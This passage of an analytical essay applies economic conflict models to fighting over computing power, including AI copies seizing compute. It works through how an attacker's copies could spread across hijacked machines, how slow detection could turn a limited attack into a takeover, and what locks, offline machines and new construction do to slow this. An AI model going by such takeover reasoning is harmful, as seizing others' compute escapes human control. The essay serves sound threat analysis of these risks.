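The sides also have more reason to fight than in the guns-and-butter model. Suppose each side keeps whatever its own compute produces and chooses the fighting share that gives it the highest income in the steady state. Raising f1 by 1 percent then increases side 1's compute by m/(1 − m) percent, multiplied by side 2's share of the total. Side 1 stops when this gain equals the lost production, which happens when

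f1/(1 − f1) = (m/(1 − m)) × (side 2's share of the compute)

When the sides are equal, each uses m/(2 − m) of its compute to fight. At m = 0.5 this is one third, the same as in the guns-and-butter model. At m = 0.9 it is 82 percent, compared with 47 percent in that model, and as m approaches 1 it approaches 100 percent, compared with 50 percent.

Settlements may also be harder to reach. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a fight can change the two sides' positions for a long time in ways that a series of short-term settlements doesn't. A side that cares enough about the future may then choose war even though settling would leave it better off today. Capturing compute that can be used to capture more compute is a clear example of such a change.

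A round in the model has no defined length. Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2010) explain in *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation* that Hirshleifer found his steady state by repeating a one-shot game until the result stopped changing, and they agree with an earlier criticism that this is "not fully dynamic". A round might take a generation for a tribe that has to raise children on the land it wins, but it might take days for software that spreads over a network.

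In Eggert and colleagues' own model, contenders look ahead and fight over a shared stock that their work builds up, such as cleared land or knowledge. Fighting and production both continue in the long run, and neither full peace nor all-out fighting is a stable outcome. More patient contenders fight less. But each contender's labour is safe from seizure, so a loser can always fight again with the strength it had before. With two contenders, they also assume that the equivalent of m is below 1. Their result is therefore reassuring only if contenders cannot seize each other's means of fighting, and they may be able to seize compute.

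### Incomes too low to survive on

Hirshleifer's second condition is that each contender's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive. With n equal contenders, the same steady-state calculation gives each an income of

(total compute) × (1 − m)/(n − m)

if one unit of compute can produce one unit of income. With 100 units of compute and a minimum income of 1, 50 contenders can survive at m = 0.5 and 10 at m = 0.9. At m = 0.99 only one can. So a single contender may be left even when m is below 1 and the fighting has a steady state, because the others can't live on what the steady state leaves them.

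Copying makes this condition harder to meet, because free entry can push the pay for work down towards running cost, which leaves little to support fighting. If a machine earns 1 by working and costs 0.5 to run, whether it works or fights, each working machine can support one fighting machine. If the running cost is 0.9, it takes nine working machines to support one fighting machine, so a contender can keep at most 10 percent of its compute fighting. If the running cost is 1, the contender can't support any fighting machines.

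Contenders that foresee this will fight less. If they subtract upkeep from income when they choose how much to fight, then at m = 0.5 and an upkeep of 0.9, the fighting share falls from 33 percent to about 3 percent. They all survive, but each machine brings in a profit of only 0.07, and an 8 percent rise in running costs would wipe that out. A contender with money from elsewhere, such as a government or a company with rich investors, could go on fighting at a loss until its rivals ran out. (These figures extend Hirshleifer's model and are not published results.)

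Contenders close to the minimum might also fight harder instead of giving up. Hirshleifer wrote that when population growth depresses incomes, "it comes to a choice between fighting and starving". Grossman and Mendoza (2002) note that he didn't model this choice explicitly, and do so themselves in *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*. In their model, people divide their time between leisure and competing for a common pool of resources. Consuming more makes a person more likely to survive to the next period, and this effect is strongest when resources are scarce. If resources are scarce enough and survival is valuable enough, everyone spends all their time competing.

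Expecting a better future intensifies competition, because it raises the value of surviving until then. Grossman and Mendoza find that if resources are scarce now, the extra competition can leave people worse off overall than if they had expected less. Something similar could happen among AI companies that are short of compute today and expect enormous profits if they survive a few more years. The result requires that survival be in doubt, so it wouldn't apply to a company that can comfortably pay its bills.

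### What replaces anarchy when it breaks down

Anarchy in Hirshleifer's sense is a kind of order, because contenders hold resources and defend them. It can break down in two ways. One is amorphy, or absence of form, which *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* defines as a situation in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea, for example, eat food where they find it and don't defend territories, because the food keeps moving. The nearest equivalent for compute might be a large population of poorly protected machines that one intruder after another uses for a few hours before moving on.

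The other form of breakdown is hierarchy, where someone gains enough control to regulate the rest. A contender that captured everyone's compute would be the extreme case, but a ruler doesn't have to win every fight. *The Origins of Governments* (Baker, Bulte and Weisdorf, 2006) models farmers who may prefer a ruler who taxes them to raiders who rob them. Hunter-gatherers ate what they found and had little to steal, so the paper treats most of human history as amorphy. Farmers had to store their crops between harvests, which attracted thieves.

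In the model, a number θ between 0 and one half measures how easily raiders can steal. Without a ruler, a fraction θ/(1 − θ) of the population raids. A ruler makes the farmers spend enough time on defence that raiding is no longer worthwhile, then taxes them as heavily as possible without driving them to raid. If land is plentiful, the model's formulas imply that farmers prefer having a ruler once θ is above about 0.38. At that point, 62 percent of people would raid if there were no ruler. Under a ruler nobody raids, but farmers spend 62 percent of their time on defence and lose 38 percent of their output to tax. Either way, farmers keep about 24 percent of what they could have produced if there were no theft.

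If attacks became common enough, owners of compute might make a similar choice and move their work to a large cloud provider that charges heavily to protect it. Compute would then become concentrated without anyone capturing it. Skaperdas (2011) argues in *Proprietary Public Finance* that anarchy tends to lead to rule by an owner who governs for profit, because self-governing groups have trouble providing security, both internally and against outsiders.

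Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, accepts Hirshleifer's conclusion that violent anarchy is fragile but adds that peaceful anarchy can also replace it. Fighting uses up resources, so contenders have a reason to agree on rules and submit to arbitration. Medieval merchants set up their own courts, and a merchant who ignored a ruling lost the business of the others. One fish seller who had sold rotten herring as good fish paid compensation to avoid this. The threat of losing business works when contenders need each other's trade, as AI companies do when they buy chips and rent data centres from one another. It would probably work less well against a contender that was about to capture everything it used to buy.

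### Whether shared aims remove a brake on fighting

So far each contender has acted as a single decision-maker, unlike human groups. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) finds that Hirshleifer's result reverses when the members of each group decide for themselves how much to fight. Fighting and production then remain stable together even if m is above 1 and each member needs a high income. The balance becomes easier to upset as m rises, when fighting takes a lot of resources, when the groups differ in how well they fight, or when they are equal in size. A higher m also reduces the number of groups that can last.

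The difference comes from free-riding. If a member of a group of 100 gives up one unit of its output to fight, and this wins the group ten units that everyone shares equally, the member gets back only a tenth of a unit, so it would rather work and let the others fight. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) argues that free-riding is milder when contenders also produce than when they only fight over a fixed prize, because each additional member is also a producer.

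The steady-state formula gives an idea of how strong this brake could be, although the calculation is simpler than Hausken's and works only for m below 1. Suppose each side has k members, who hold equal parts of its compute and keep what their own part produces. With two equal sides, the condition for the fighting share becomes

f/(1 − f) = m/(2k(1 − m))

At m = 0.9, a side that acts as one mind uses 82 percent of its compute to fight. With ten members the share falls to 31 percent, and with 100 members to 4 percent.

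Copies that share an aim, like the members of a superorganism, would have no reason to free-ride, so replacing people with such copies might remove the brake that free-riding puts on fighting. This is an inference from models of people, and nobody appears to have tested it. If both sides lost the brake, they would fight much more, and at a high m they would lose the stability that Hausken found. If only one side lost it, the other would be at a serious disadvantage even at a low m. In the same calculation, a side that acts as one mind ends up with about 75 percent of the compute against a side of ten free-riders at m = 0.5, and about 87 percent at m = 0.9.

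The change might be smaller than this. Copies of current models don't reliably cooperate with each other, and agents with their own aims could keep captured machines for themselves instead of handing them to their owner. Companies and armies also already limit free-riding with pay, orders and punishment. Free-riding probably holds back loose alliances the most. It probably matters least in a company whose managers decide how to use all its machines, because such a company already acts almost like a single mind, whether people or AIs do the work.

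### What slows the feedback

Captured compute may arrive damaged or locked. Suppose two sides have 100 machines each and side 1 captures 20 of side 2's. If all of them work, side 1 leads 120 to 80, a ratio of 1.5. If half are broken, it leads 110 to 80, or 1.38. If side 2 has locked them so that no one else can use them, side 1 still leads 100 to 80, or 1.25, because side 2 has lost them.

Locks therefore remove only part of the attacker's advantage over its victim. They matter more when there are other contenders. If the captured machines worked, side 1 would have 120 to use against a third contender with 100, but if they are locked it has only 100, as before. It could still become the largest contender by destroying what others have, but it couldn't use one victim's compute to overwhelm the next.

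An attacker who takes control of a machine over a network usually leaves it in its owner's building, where the owner can disconnect it or cut the power after noticing the intrusion. The attacker's gains then depend on how many other machines each hijacked machine captures before its owner takes it back, much as the spread of a disease depends on how many people each patient infects. Suppose a machine running the attacker's copies captures another every five days on average, and owners recover their machines after three days. Each hijacked machine then captures 0.6 others. If the attacker has 100 machines of its own, the number of hijacked machines levels off at about 150.

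If owners take four and a half days to notice an intrusion, each hijacked machine captures 0.9 others, and the attacker holds about 900. If they take ten days, each captures two others, and the number grows until the attacker runs out of targets it can break into. In this calculation, which is not a published result, a modest delay in noticing intrusions lets a limited attack become a takeover.

To keep machines after their owners notice, an attacker has to hold the buildings or move the hardware. Either way, it needs electricity, cooling and people to do the physical work, and in most places it would also have to defeat the police or an army. Copies can't yet supply most of this. Seizing data centres by force therefore involves many of the delays that slow the conquest of people, though guarding a captured machine is still easier than ruling a captured population.

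The simple version of the model also assumes that all compute can be seized, and the result changes a lot if some is safe. If two equal sides each keep most of their compute out of the other's reach, leaving only a fraction s contested, and side 1 gets slightly ahead, a round of fighting multiplies its percentage lead by about s × m. The lead shrinks as long as s × m is below 1, so if a fifth of compute is contested, the balance is stable for any m below 5. In that case, at m = 2, a side with a 20 percent higher fighting share ends up with about 106 machines to its rival's 94. It would have taken everything if all compute were contested. Keeping some machines off the network may therefore do more to prevent a takeover than making attacks less decisive.

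New construction can have the same effect, since a contender that keeps losing machines may be able to buy new ones. If the world's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, about 70 percent of the machines at the end of a year are new. Suppose the two sides fight over the existing machines once a year and then get equal numbers of new ones. A small lead fades as long as m is below 3.4. But if they fight every week, compute grows by only about 2.4 percent between rounds, and the lead fades only if m is below about 1.02.

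New machines help the weaker side catch up only if it gets a larger share of them than it has of existing compute. If each side can buy only in proportion to the compute it already has, perhaps because its income depends on that compute, both sides grow and the ratio between them stays the same. A side that captured enough compute might also outbid its rivals for new chips, or persuade chipmakers to stop supplying those rivals.
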